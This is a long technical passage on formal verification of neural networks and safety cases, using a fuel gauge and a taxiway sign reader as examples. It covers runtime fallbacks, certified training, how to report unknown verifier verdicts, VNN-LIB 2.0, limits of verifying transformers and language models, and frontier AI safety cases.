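Tests are the obvious choice if the requirement is a failure rate. With proofs for 92% of the expected readings, 239 independent tests on the other 8%, with no failures, would support the 0.1% claim in the table (see section 6 for the calculation).

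Even if only 0.1% of readings are wrong, they could be a serious problem if they occur close together. Readings a second apart in the same turn are nearly identical, so a crew circling with little fuel might see the same overstatement for several minutes. An average over all flights would hide this. For a fuel gauge, the share of flights with a dangerous error is probably more useful than the share of readings, and measuring it requires testing on whole flights.

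How much a safety case can rely on testing also depends on how serious a failure would be. Cofer suggests that regulators could treat a network as a black box and rely largely on testing if its failure would have only minor effects. For more critical components, Cofer wants a reason to believe there is no unintended behaviour. Formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data could provide that reason.

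Because the network has only three inputs, the team could test it exhaustively. Cofer lists rounding the inputs to a fixed set of values as one option for simple systems. If each input had 50 values in each of the 40 regions, each region would contain 125,000 combinations, and testing all 40 regions would take 5 million runs of the network. In service, every reading would then be rounded to an input the team had tested. This could support a claim that uses the word "never", provided the rounding error also fits within the 50 kg.

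### A runtime check with a safe fallback

Before each reading, the fuel gauge could check which region its inputs fall in. In the 960 proved regions it would show the network's estimate, and in the other 40 it would show a backup estimate from a simple formula that always underestimates the fuel. The team can then restore the 50 kg limit, but only as a claim about the gauge, because the network could still be badly wrong in the unproved regions, where the gauge doesn't show its estimate.

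The backup has to be safe in the conditions where the system uses it. If the simple formula understates the fuel by up to 300 kg, the display might suddenly drop by that much at the start of a turn. With little fuel left, this could lead the crew to divert or declare an emergency unnecessarily. The check can also fail if its inputs are wrong. If the roll sensor sticks at zero, the gauge will treat a steep turn as level flight and show the network's estimate.

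Some checks compare the outputs instead. In a collision-avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network produced one plan and another part of the system produced a backup. A separate program predicted where each plan would take the aircraft relative to an intruder, then selected one. The test scenarios included a deliberately defective network. Testing any fallback this way is a good idea, because a working network might never trigger it.

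A component with hundreds of inputs can't easily store a list of proved regions, but it could run a fast verifier on each new input and use the fallback whenever the verdict is unknown. In Ducoffe and colleagues' results, CROWN alone left 446 of the 1,000 points unproved for one network and 471 for the other. All but 4 and 23 of those, respectively, were unstable, so the check would have sent few points to the fallback unnecessarily. However, a system that used its fallback for almost half of its inputs would not be much use, and these networks were research prototypes.

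### Retraining for verifiability

If a network is hard to verify, the team can train another one that is easier to verify. Certified training does this by using a verifier's bounds during training.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For robustness, a team would like to reduce the highest loss anywhere in the box around each training example. Calculating that exactly is as hard as verification, but an attack gives a value that is too low and interval bounds give one that is too high. Recent methods train on a mixture of the two:

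$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{loss under attack} + \alpha\cdot\text{loss from interval bounds}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives adversarial training, which usually produces networks that resist attacks but are very hard to verify. Networks trained with $\alpha = 1$ are easy to verify but less accurate. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) reduced $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 on one set of images. Accuracy rose throughout, while the share of images with a robustness proof rose at first and then fell sharply.

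Interval bounds are the loosest ones in section 2, but training with tighter bounds has usually given worse networks, probably because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to reduce. The team can still use a much tighter verifier after training.

Melis and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network to resist attacks. They then trained a second network of the same design on a mixture like the one above. In place of the ordinary loss under attack, they penalised differences between the second network's answer on the attacked image and the teacher's answer on the original. The "proved robust" column shows how often α,β-CROWN could prove that no pixel change up to the stated size would make the second network wrong.

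| Images (largest pixel change) | Accuracy, teacher | Accuracy, certified training | Survived attack, certified training | Proved robust, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0.1) | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits (0.3) | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Photos in 10 categories (2/255) | 88.7% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Photos in 10 categories (8/255) | 73.6% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
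| Photos in 200 categories (1/255) | 46.8% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Accuracy falls by almost nothing on the digits and by nearly 20 percentage points on the photos with the larger pixel change. The mixture is still a big improvement on interval bounds alone, which gave 67.5% accuracy and proofs for 56.0% of images in the third row's setting. In the fourth row's setting, a network designed to limit how fast its output can change had proofs for 40.4% of images.

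Melis and colleagues tried only ten images per teacher network and proved robustness for none of them within 1,000 seconds each. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested similar teachers on 500 images each. The verifier proved robustness for 1.2% of the photos in 10 categories with the smaller pixel change, and for 17.4% of those in 200 categories. A verifier can therefore sometimes prove robustness for networks trained only against attacks.

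De Palma's results also show that retraining can greatly reduce the number of unknown verdicts. With the smaller pixel change on the photos in 10 categories, the teacher left roughly 72% of images with neither a successful attack nor a proof, while the certified network left about 6%. (These are estimates, because the proof rates come from the first 500 images and the attack results from the full test set.) But the certified network misclassified 18.5% of unaltered images, compared with 11.8% for the teacher. If attacks are unlikely and ordinary mistakes are dangerous, the system might be less safe after retraining, even though its safety case has far fewer unknown verdicts.

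These drawbacks may not apply to a small network with three inputs, and the fuel team would have to measure them on its own network. It should decide beforehand how much accuracy it can give up. Version 2 also needs a full set of new proofs and tests, and the verifier could return unknown for some regions that the team had proved for version 1.

### Withholding approval

Withholding approval makes sense if a violation could be catastrophic, the bounds are too loose to limit its size, and there is no trusted fallback. It also makes sense if an attacker can choose the inputs, because tests and a low expected failure rate would then provide little evidence about the risk.

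Refusing approval may do little harm. Cofer notes that some of the simpler aviation uses of machine learning have existing alternatives, and that the network is used to save memory or computing time. But the alternative may have its own faults. If the existing fuel gauge sometimes overstates the fuel by 200 kg, keeping it because the new one has unknown verdicts could make flying more dangerous. The person deciding should compare the two gauges against the same requirement. Approval can also be partial, with the new gauge recording its estimates on real flights while the crew sees only the old one.

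For the invented gauge, the weaker 80 kg claim is probably the best choice if the airline can carry the extra reserve. It covers the whole range and needs no new software. If the reserve can't increase, the exhaustive test is worth trying before the runtime check, because it could avoid misleading low readings in the air. Retraining would come after these because it discards 960 proofs to fix 40 regions.

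### Doubts that remain

Some doubt will remain whatever the team chooses. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes Bloomfield and Rushby's categories of residual doubt, which give the team a way to look for problems in the new argument. For the fuel gauge with a runtime check, they might include the following:

| Kind of doubt | What it concerns | Example for the fuel gauge |
|---|---|---|
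| Deductiveness | Whether the reasoning is logically complete | The list of regions has a narrow gap that neither the proofs nor the fallback cover. |
| Evidential | Whether the evidence is reliable | A bug in the verifier produced a false proof. |
| Interior | Whether valid reasoning is also sound in the context of use | The argument treats measured roll as actual roll, but the sensor lags in fast turns. |
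| Contextual | Whether outside conditions may change | A new type of fuel has a different density. |

The team can fix the gap in the list and check the proofs with another program. It can't prevent every change in outside conditions, but it can monitor those conditions in service. For example, it could compare the gauge's readings with the amount of fuel pumped in at each refuelling and investigate if they start to differ.

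The team can accept an unknown verdict as a residual doubt only if somebody has shown that a violation would be tolerable. If the reserve covers 80 kg, it doesn't matter much whether the 50 kg property is true, and the safety case can leave that question open. Running out of verification budget is not enough reason to accept the doubt, because it doesn't show that the harm would be limited if the property is false.

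## How to report unknown verdicts

A reviewer can check the team's decision about what to claim only if the report covers every property the team tried to prove, including those left undecided. The report also needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the verification runs.

### A worked example

Suppose a network reads airport taxiway signs from an aircraft's camera. The team picks 1,000 recorded images and runs one query per image to check whether changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range can make the network misread the sign. The verifier proves that this can't happen for 780 of the images. The team finds counterexamples for 35, and the verdict for the other 185 is unknown.

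The property is false for at least 35 of the images and at most 220, so

$$\frac{35}{1000} = 3.5\% \;\le\; \text{violation rate} \;\le\; \frac{35+185}{1000} = 22.0\%.$$

If the team drops the unknown queries, the rate becomes 35 out of 815, or 4.3%, which is inside the range but close to its most favourable end. Dropping them amounts to assuming that only about 8 of the 185 have a counterexample, and the verdicts are not evidence for that.

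A larger sample wouldn't narrow the range much. With 10,000 images and the same share of unknown verdicts, the range would still be 18.5 percentage points wide. Sampling error widens it further. If the 1,000 images are a random sample of everything the camera recorded, the range for all the recordings is roughly 2.5% to 25%.

If the images are not a random sample, the rate may apply only to those images, so the report has to explain how the team chose them. For example, Ladner and colleagues explain that the contest version of Kaulen's benchmark (section 5) deliberately includes hard problems. For each of the six networks, α,β-CROWN had already timed out on three of the ten properties. The selection makes sense for comparing tools, but anyone who took 30% as the usual timeout rate would overestimate it at least twofold, since no network's rate was above 14.3%.

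### Details of the unknown verdicts

The report should break down the 185 unknown verdicts by cause and give the bracket on the margin (section 4). In this example, the margin on unaltered images averages about 6.

| Cause | Queries | Lowest certified bound | Lowest margin found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose relaxation | 96 | −31 | 0.8 |
| Time ran out while the bound was still rising | 52 | −2.4 | 0.5 |
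| Margin close to zero | 21 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Result within rounding error | 4 | −0.00004 | 0.00002 |
| Verifier ran out of memory | 12 | None | 1.9 |

The two numbers in each row are lower and upper bounds on the worst margin in that group. A reviewer can see that more time might settle many of the 52 timeouts, and that the 21 queries with margins close to zero are a matter for the engineers who set the limit. The bounds for individual queries can go in an attached file.

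The attack needs its own entry, because an unknown verdict can follow a very brief or very long search for counterexamples. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* shows that the tool labels its results "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 contest, NNV ran a fixed number of simulations to look for counterexamples before trying to prove the property. Another team might run millions of PGD steps first, and its unknown verdicts would carry the same label.

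A version number may not be enough to identify the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues list the exact code commit for most tools, but NNV also used different approaches on different benchmarks, so a reviewer would need the settings as well. The network file needs a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Vehicle is a tool that passes properties to a verifier, and its manual page *Verifying a specification* warns that the tool does not detect changes to a network file during a run. Comparing hashes from before and after the run will usually reveal such a change.

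### The finished table

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Sign reader, version 3.2, with file hash |
| Property | Changing each pixel by up to 2/255 never makes the network misread the sign |
| Queries | 1,000 images, chosen at random from 48,000 recordings before the first run; none removed since |
| Proved | 780 (78.0%) |
| Violated | 35 (3.5%), all confirmed on the aircraft's computer |
| Unknown | 185 (18.5%); causes and brackets attached |
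| Violation rate | 3.5% to 22.0% of the sample; roughly 2.5% to 25% of all recordings |
| Attack | PGD against each wrong label, 100 restarts of 200 steps |
| Verifier | Tool A, with code commit and settings file |
| Time budget | One hour per query for each tool, fixed beforehand |
| Numerical tolerance | None; a counterexample must lie inside the input set and give a margin of zero or less on the aircraft's computer |
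| Reruns | Tool A left 241 queries unknown. Tool B proved 52 of these and found counterexamples for 4. |

Tool A's first run settled 759 queries, and 31 of them (4.1%) had counterexamples. Tool B settled 56 more in the reruns, and 4 of those (7.1%) had counterexamples. Four is a small number, but the difference gives some reason to suspect that harder queries have counterexamples more often, which is another argument against dropping the unknown ones.

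The safety case itself needs only a short summary that refers to the table:

> For 780 of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the verifier proved that small pixel changes cannot make the network misread the sign. We found counterexamples for 35, and 185 remain undecided. The violation rate in this sample is therefore between 3.5% and 22.0%, and we assume 25% in the safety argument to allow for sampling error.

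### Tables with three results and two true states

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a diagnostic test comes back neither positive nor negative. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, cite a finding that 40% of studies of one type of heart scan left such results out of the analysis. They also cite a review in which only a third of studies adequately reported how often inconclusive results occurred and how the researchers handled them. Leaving out inconclusive results can make a test look more accurate than it is, because the remaining patients are clearly ill or clearly healthy.

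The usual remedy is a table with three rows for the test results and two columns for the patient's true state. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* uses such a table for a breast cancer test in which a doctor draws cells from a lump with a thin needle. The percentages below follow from its published figures.

| Test result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer |
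|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.8% | 0.2% |
| Suspect | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| Negative | 2.6% | 94.6% |

The test's sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom it identifies. It is 84.8% if every suspect result counts as an error, 97.4% if every suspect result counts as correct, and 97.0% if the researchers leave those patients out. As with the taxiway signs, leaving out the inconclusive cases gives almost the same figure as the most favourable assumption. The table also shows that a suspect result is evidence of cancer, because it is 2.4 times as common among patients with cancer as among those without. That figure is the likelihood ratio from section 6.

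Much of this transfers to verification. The rows become "proved", "violated" and "unknown", and the columns "property true" and "property false". Stahlmann and colleagues distinguish uninterpretable results, such as a blurred image, from intermediate ones, where the test worked but the value fell between positive and negative. A verifier crash resembles an uninterpretable result, while lower and upper bounds just either side of zero are more like an intermediate one.

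The main obstacle is assigning queries to columns, because a verification team has no independent way to look up whether a property is true. A doctor, by comparison, can often learn the patient's true state from another examination. The team can fill in the whole table for a benchmark with known answers, or for a sample of queries that it later settles with much more computing time. For its own 1,000 queries, it knows only the three row totals and can't split the 185 between the columns.

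Even the sample can give misleading results if the verification team can settle only the easier queries in it. A comparable problem occurs in medicine, where patients with a positive first test are often more likely to get the second examination, which makes the first test look more sensitive than it is. Correcting for this in the breast cancer study lowered the sensitivity among patients with a clear result from 97.0% to 86.3%.

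The medical rule for counting inconclusive results also needs changing for verifiers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a cautious approach called "intention to diagnose", which counts an inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* uses this approach for ChatGPT's classifications of 300 masses as malignant or benign, and adds a second analysis without the inconclusive answers. Applied to a verifier, the rule would measure how often the verifier fails to give the right answer, but a safety case must state how often the network violates the property. The cautious choice is then to count every unknown verdict as a violation. Stahlmann and colleagues cite evidence that intention-to-diagnose can substantially bias estimates of accuracy. A similar objection applies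 to the 22.0% only if someone presents it as an estimate instead of an upper limit.

### Reporting the part that was proved

The table counts a query as unknown even if the verifier proved most of it before stopping. Ordinary software verification has a way to keep such partial results. A model checker, which is a program that tries to explore every state another program can reach, often runs out of time or memory and then reports nothing useful. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) proposed that it should instead return a condition $\Psi$ such that the checked program meets its specification as long as it stays in states where $\Psi$ holds. If the proof is complete, $\Psi$ is "true", meaning no restriction. If the checker stops early, $\Psi$ describes what it managed to prove.

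One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first counts to a million in a loop, and the second multiplies two variables, set to 5 and 6, and checks that the product is at least 5. One analysis could handle the loop but not the multiplication, so it returned the condition that the product must pass the check. A second analysis could easily do the multiplication but would have had to step through the loop a million times. Given the first analysis's condition, it checked only the multiplication branch, and together the two proved the whole program correct. *Model Checker Execution Reports* (2016) uses such output to report on unfinished runs, and describes related work that directs tests at the parts a verifier did not cover.

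For a neural network, the natural condition is that the input lies in a piece that branch and bound has already proved. In the stopped run from section 5, the condition would be "$x_1$ is zero or less". A report can also combine the conditions from two sound tools, because the property holds for every input that meets either condition.

The method works less well for the sign reader. The verifier would usually split on neuron states, so the condition would be a long list of them. An engineer would learn little from that list, although a program could check whether an image satisfies the condition by running the network. Beyer and colleagues also use old conditions to speed up checks after a small change to a program, but a retrained network needs new proofs.

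A report should give the condition itself, or the share of realistic inputs that satisfy it, rather than the share of the input box's volume. For images, the volume share means very little. If a verifier proves the property for a box that is 99.9% as wide as the original in each of 3,072 dimensions, it has covered $0.999^{3072}$ of the volume, which is less than 5%.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 standardises

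Most verifiers accept queries written in VNN-LIB, with the network in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, and tools implemented incompatible variants of it. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a new version in December 2025, with a formal grammar and semantics, a standard command for running verifiers, and a way for verifiers to report what they support.

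The new version, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), settles some of the details a reviewer needs by requiring each query to declare its number types. Anyone who writes a query with the type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may be wrong for the network as it runs on a computer. The VNN-LIB Solver Database collects the capabilities that verifiers report, which can help a team recognise when an unsupported operation caused an unknown verdict.

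The formal semantics does not include unknown results. A query is either satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and Roy and colleagues define a verifier's output as either a judgement that the query is unsatisfiable or an input that satisfies it. This is reasonable because "unknown" describes a run of a tool rather than the query, but the team still needs its own definitions for the causes and brackets in its report.

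The report should also translate the standard's terms. A query describes a counterexample, so "satisfiable" means that the network violates the property. Someone who reads "sat: 35" could easily think that the network satisfied the property 35 times.

A query file alone doesn't identify the network, because the standard keeps queries independent of any particular ONNX file by design. Roy and colleagues stress that users should record both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, which some currently omit. Ladner and colleagues report that tools in the 2026 contest fell back to the version 1.0 query when they couldn't handle something in version 2.0. The report should therefore record which file the verifier actually read.

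### Misleading ways to present the results

A team can make its results look better by changing the property after seeing the verdicts. Suppose the sign-reader team reduces the pixel change to 1/255 for the 185 unknown queries and proves 120 of them. It can then report that it has proved the property for 900 images at 1/255, because its 780 proofs at 2/255 also cover smaller changes, but the number of original queries proved is still 780. It also has to show that 1/255 is enough for the camera's real noise, and check whether the 35 counterexamples lie within the smaller limit.

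Reporting only the results of the tool with the most proofs can hide disagreements between tools. Suppose a third tool reports 930 proofs for the original queries. That looks much better than 780, but if 6 of those proofs are for images with confirmed counterexamples, the tool has a bug and the other 924 proofs need checking too. A team can combine proofs from several sound tools, but the report should list every tool the team ran and every case where the tools' results conflicted.

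A verified share can also mislead if the report calls it "accuracy" without giving the denominator. Ladner and colleagues list results for a network that classifies photos into 10 categories. It classified 8,354 of 10,000 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 6,604 of them and timed out on 658. If all the other runs ended with an answer, the remaining 1,092 correctly classified images have counterexamples. The same 6,604 proofs can then produce three different percentages:

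| Denominator | Images | Share proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 10,000 | 66.0% |
| Correctly classified images | 8,354 | 79.1% |
| Correctly classified images with a proof or counterexample | 7,696 | 85.8% |

Ladner and colleagues use the first denominator and list the timeouts next to the result, so a reader can work out the range. The network is both correct and robust on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the test images. For a wider version of the network, the verifier proved robustness for 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%, so the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust, but a report that gave only the proved shares would make the first look almost six percentage points better.

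## When most of a large AI system cannot be verified

The fuel gauge and the sign reader in the last two sections were small enough for a verifier to analyse, and their teams could write down exactly what each network must never do. But the large language model behind a chatbot is far too big for current verifiers, and nobody has a formula for most of the things it shouldn't do.

### What verifiers can do with transformers

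Language models are transformers, which are networks built around attention layers. An attention layer compares the parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and mixes information between those that match well.

The vision-transformer benchmark from section 5 contains two small models. Kaulen and colleagues explain that its proposers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. One model has two layers and the other has three. Each has about 70,000 parameters, a millionth as many as a language model with 70 billion, and classifies only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, the best tool settled about 62% of the selected problems in both 2025 and 2026, excluding ACT's unconfirmed proofs.

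The number of parameters is a poor guide by itself, though. These are α,β-CROWN's results on four of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image generators, some with transformer layers | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
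| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

The image generators are easier to verify than their size suggests because they have only five inputs, which a verifier can split many times. The large image classifier has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool settled all of its problems. Part of the difference is that the proposers removed the easy vision-transformer problems, but attention is also harder to bound than the ReLUs in the image classifier.

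### Why attention is hard to bound

A ReLU has one input and bends at one point. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the network's input. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, their product has two simple lower bounds:

$$qk \ge -q-k-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \ge q+k-1.$$

They follow from the fact that $(1+q)(1+k)$ and $(1-q)(1-k)$ are never negative.

Suppose a toy network sets both $q$ and $k$ equal to its input $x$ and returns $qk + x$. The output is $x^2 + x$, which is never below −0.25. The first lower bound on the output is $-x-1$, which can be as low as −2, and the second is $3x-1$, which can be as low as −4. A verifier that uses only one of these bounds can't prove that the output is at least −1.5. But adding three quarters of the first bound to one quarter of the second gives −1 for every $x$, which proves it.

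In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) search for the best mixture of bounds for each product, much as newer tools adjust CROWN's slopes. The previous method always used the first bound. Even the best mixture leaves an error of 0.75 in the toy network, and a real transformer has many more products. For a 20-word sentence, one attention layer of the size they tested computes 204,800 products just to compare the words with each other.

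The tests covered ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The largest had six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The property to prove was that a model's answer stays the same when one word's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) moves by up to a given distance. The new method proved this for about the same distances as the old one with one layer, and for distances up to 3.6 times as large with six. This improvement doesn't show that the proofs reach as far as the word's synonyms.

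These models read a sentence and return one label, whereas a chatbot writes its answer word by word and feeds each word back into the model. Liu and colleagues say transformer verification is still "at a very early stage". *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal fairness certificates for language models, but it too starts from small changes such as swapping a word for a synonym.

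Memory is another limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that standard programs for interval bounds and CROWN keep all weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. The coefficients can take up far more space than the weights. A verifier that bounds every value in one layer in terms of every value in the previous layer needs one coefficient for each pair. With 20 words and 512 values per word, that is about 105 million coefficients, or 0.4 gigabytes. With 1,000 words and 4,096 values each, it is about 17 trillion, or 67 terabytes.

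Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over several GPUs, using techniques from training large models. This makes larger networks feasible but doesn't tighten the bounds.

### A box is not a meaning

α,β-CROWN appears to succeed completely on the text classifiers in the table, since its 1,080 answers were 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Both classifiers have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can admit that it is one. The other recognises medical queries, where bad advice could hurt someone.

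But Sentence-BERT, a much larger network, first turns each sentence into a vector called an embedding, and the classifier receives 30 numbers instead of the sentence. To write a property, the proposers took a sentence and generated variants by changing characters, replacing words and rephrasing the whole sentence. They embedded all the variants and found the smallest box containing their embeddings. The property is that the classifier gives the right label at every point in the box.

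*NLP Verification* (2024), which describes this method, uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such boxes and the sentences they are meant to represent. A new paraphrase can easily land outside the box. Suppose its 30 coordinates vary independently and follow the same distribution as those of the $n$ variants that define the box. In each coordinate, the new value lies inside the range of the others unless it is the highest or lowest of all $n+1$. The chance that it lies inside the box is therefore

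$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^{30}.$$

If coordinates were independent, the chance that a new paraphrase lands inside a box built from known variants would be 5% for 20 variants, 55% for 100 and 94% for 1,000. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real coordinates aren't independent and real users may phrase things in ways that none of the variants resemble. A team could measure the share directly by holding back some paraphrases and counting how many land inside the boxes.

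The gap also means that a box can contain the embedding of a sentence with a different meaning, for which the label required by the property would be wrong. The box contains many points that don't correspond to any sentence. A counterexample at one of those points makes the property false, but no user could trigger it. The 662 counterexamples therefore don't show that the classifiers mislabel 662 sentences. *NLP Verification* recommends reporting measurements of the gap, and a safety case that relies on such proofs should include them.

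### No formula for "harmless"

For the text classifiers, each sentence has a right answer. For a chatbot, the team wants to prove that no answer is harmful. To do this, a verifier needs a margin, a function that is positive for every harmless answer and negative for every harmful one, and nobody knows how to write it.

A list of forbidden phrases is precise, but an answer can be dangerous without containing any of them. A second network trained to score harmfulness also gives a precise margin, but it makes mistakes, and a proof would show only that the chatbot never produces an answer that this network scores as harmful. Human judgement may be closer to what the team means, but people disagree, and a verifier can't calculate with their opinions.

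The text of a chatbot's answer may not be enough to determine whether the answer is harmful, because that can depend on facts outside the network. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for an adult but dangerous for a small child, and the chatbot may have no information about who is asking.

A team can instead estimate how often people judge the answers harmful. This gives a rate rather than a guarantee that no answer is harmful, and it still requires a consistent way to judge each answer. By the reasoning in section 6, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in a billion is harmful takes about 3 billion harmless answers in a row. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to sample harmful answers more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for bounding such rare events.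 According to the paper, research on certifying transformers has concentrated on small changes to the input, and adapting established rare-event methods to language models remains an open challenge. Like the failure rates in section 6, such a bound offers little protection against an attacker.

### Queries that nobody posed

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer patients' messages. A small filter passes emergencies to a nurse, and a language model answers everything else. The model can also draft prescriptions, which a short program blocks unless a doctor has signed them.

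| Part | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency filter | It flags every point in 1,000 boxes around emergency messages | 960 proved, 40 unknown |
| Prescription check | No prescription goes out without a doctor's signature | Proved |
| Language model | Its advice is never harmful | No query |

The hospital could truthfully report that it has proved 96% of its queries (961 of 1,001), but none of the 1,001 covers the language model, which writes all the advice.

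An unknown verdict comes with a precise property, a cause and usually lower and upper bounds on the margin. The team can give the verifier more time, strengthen the attack or estimate how often similar properties turn out to be false. None of this is possible for a claim that nobody has written as a formal property. Much faster verifiers might resolve the 40 unknown verdicts, but the last row would stay the same until somebody wrote down a property. A safety case should therefore list claims without a formal property separately and give the evidence for each, such as tests, monitoring or limits on use.

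A few proofs can make a whole AI system look safer than it is. Suppose an AI assistant has a filter that detects emergencies. If missed emergencies cause 2% of the harm the assistant does and bad advice causes the rest, even a perfect filter would leave 98% of the harm in place.

A proof about a small part can still support a strong claim if that part controls what the rest of the system can do. The prescription check works whatever the language model writes, as long as every prescription must pass through it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests similar targets for formal verification, including the software around an AI system, the code it writes and the measures that contain it. The hospital can claim that the assistant never issues an unsigned prescription, but the proof does not show that the assistant's advice is harmless.

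### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees to the behaviour of whole AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on a probability.

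An example is an AI system that chooses hourly doses for a drug pump. The specification is that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds 20 units. The world model is that the body removes at least 10% of the drug every hour. If a cap stops any dose from adding more than 1.8 units, the concentration in a patient who starts with none of the drug can never exceed $1.8/0.10 = 18$ units. Because the cap applies to every dose, the proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses them.

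Suppose a patient with kidney disease removes only 5% of the drug per hour. The concentration can then rise towards 36 units, passing 20 at the sixteenth dose. The proof contains no error, but its world model is wrong for this patient.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates this problem and asks for world models that over-approximate the possible effects where feasible. If the model allows for removal rates as low as 5%, the cap must fall to 1 unit per dose. That protects the patient with kidney disease, but a patient who removes 10% can never get above 10 units, which may be too little for the drug to work. A cautious world model, like a loose relaxation, can rule out safe systems.

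The main doubt about the approach is whether anyone can write a good enough world model and specification for a general-purpose system. The pump's world model may need only one removal rate. For the hospital's language model, the world model would have to cover what patients do with the advice, including patients who misread it or leave out a symptom. Proponents answer that a world model doesn't have to be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. This is convincing for the pump, but helps much less when the specification is "do no harm", because almost any detail of a patient's life could matter.

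Doubt about the world model also limits the final guarantee. Suppose a proof bounds the chance of harm at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof guarantees nothing in that case, so the overall bound is slightly above 5%, and a stronger verifier can't bring it below 5%.

*The Singapore Consensus* describes quantitative guarantees as a potentially strong foundation for safe systems, but concludes that the methods of 2025 could not give strong assurance about the behavior of frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models). The transformer results from 2026 are progress on much smaller models and don't change that conclusion.

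### Compact proofs

Another line of research tries to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. The aim is to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right.

The most direct way to prove a network's exact accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This is feasible for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, which give about 17 million inputs, but lists of ten give more than a billion billion. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once. If researchers find that the network mostly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, they can check that mechanism directly and assume the worst about everything else that affects the answer.

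*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a tension between the tightness of a bound and the compactness of its proof, and in its experiments shorter proofs gave looser bounds. To measure how much a proof relies on understanding the network, the paper counts the numbers that the proof's explanation leaves to be filled in by observation. Proofs with more such numbers tended to be longer, although the paper calls this correlation only suggestive.

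A compact proof always produces some bound, so it never ends in an unknown verdict. But a bound that guarantees only 30% accuracy for a network that is right 99% of the time is about as useful as an unknown verdict. Even a tight bound describes only average accuracy, so it has the same weakness against attackers as a failure rate.

To verify a language model, researchers would need both a good explanation of the mechanism and a definition of a correct answer. Finding explanations for much larger networks may become easier, but researchers would still have to define a correct answer.

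### Safety cases for frontier AI

Published frameworks for frontier AI safety cases allow for formal evidence, but little of it is expected soon. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could at first rely on evaluations showing that a system lacks a dangerous capability, and that mathematical models and formal proofs might follow in the longer term. The UK's AI Security Institute helped publish an early template for a safety case based on such evaluations, covering cyberattacks.

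*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calls this an "inability" argument. It doesn't require a general definition of harmlessness, because a system that can't do something dangerous won't do it by mistake or on request. But the argument fails as soon as a new version gains the capability, and failing to bring out a capability doesn't prove it is absent, just as a failed attack on a network doesn't prove that every attack would fail.

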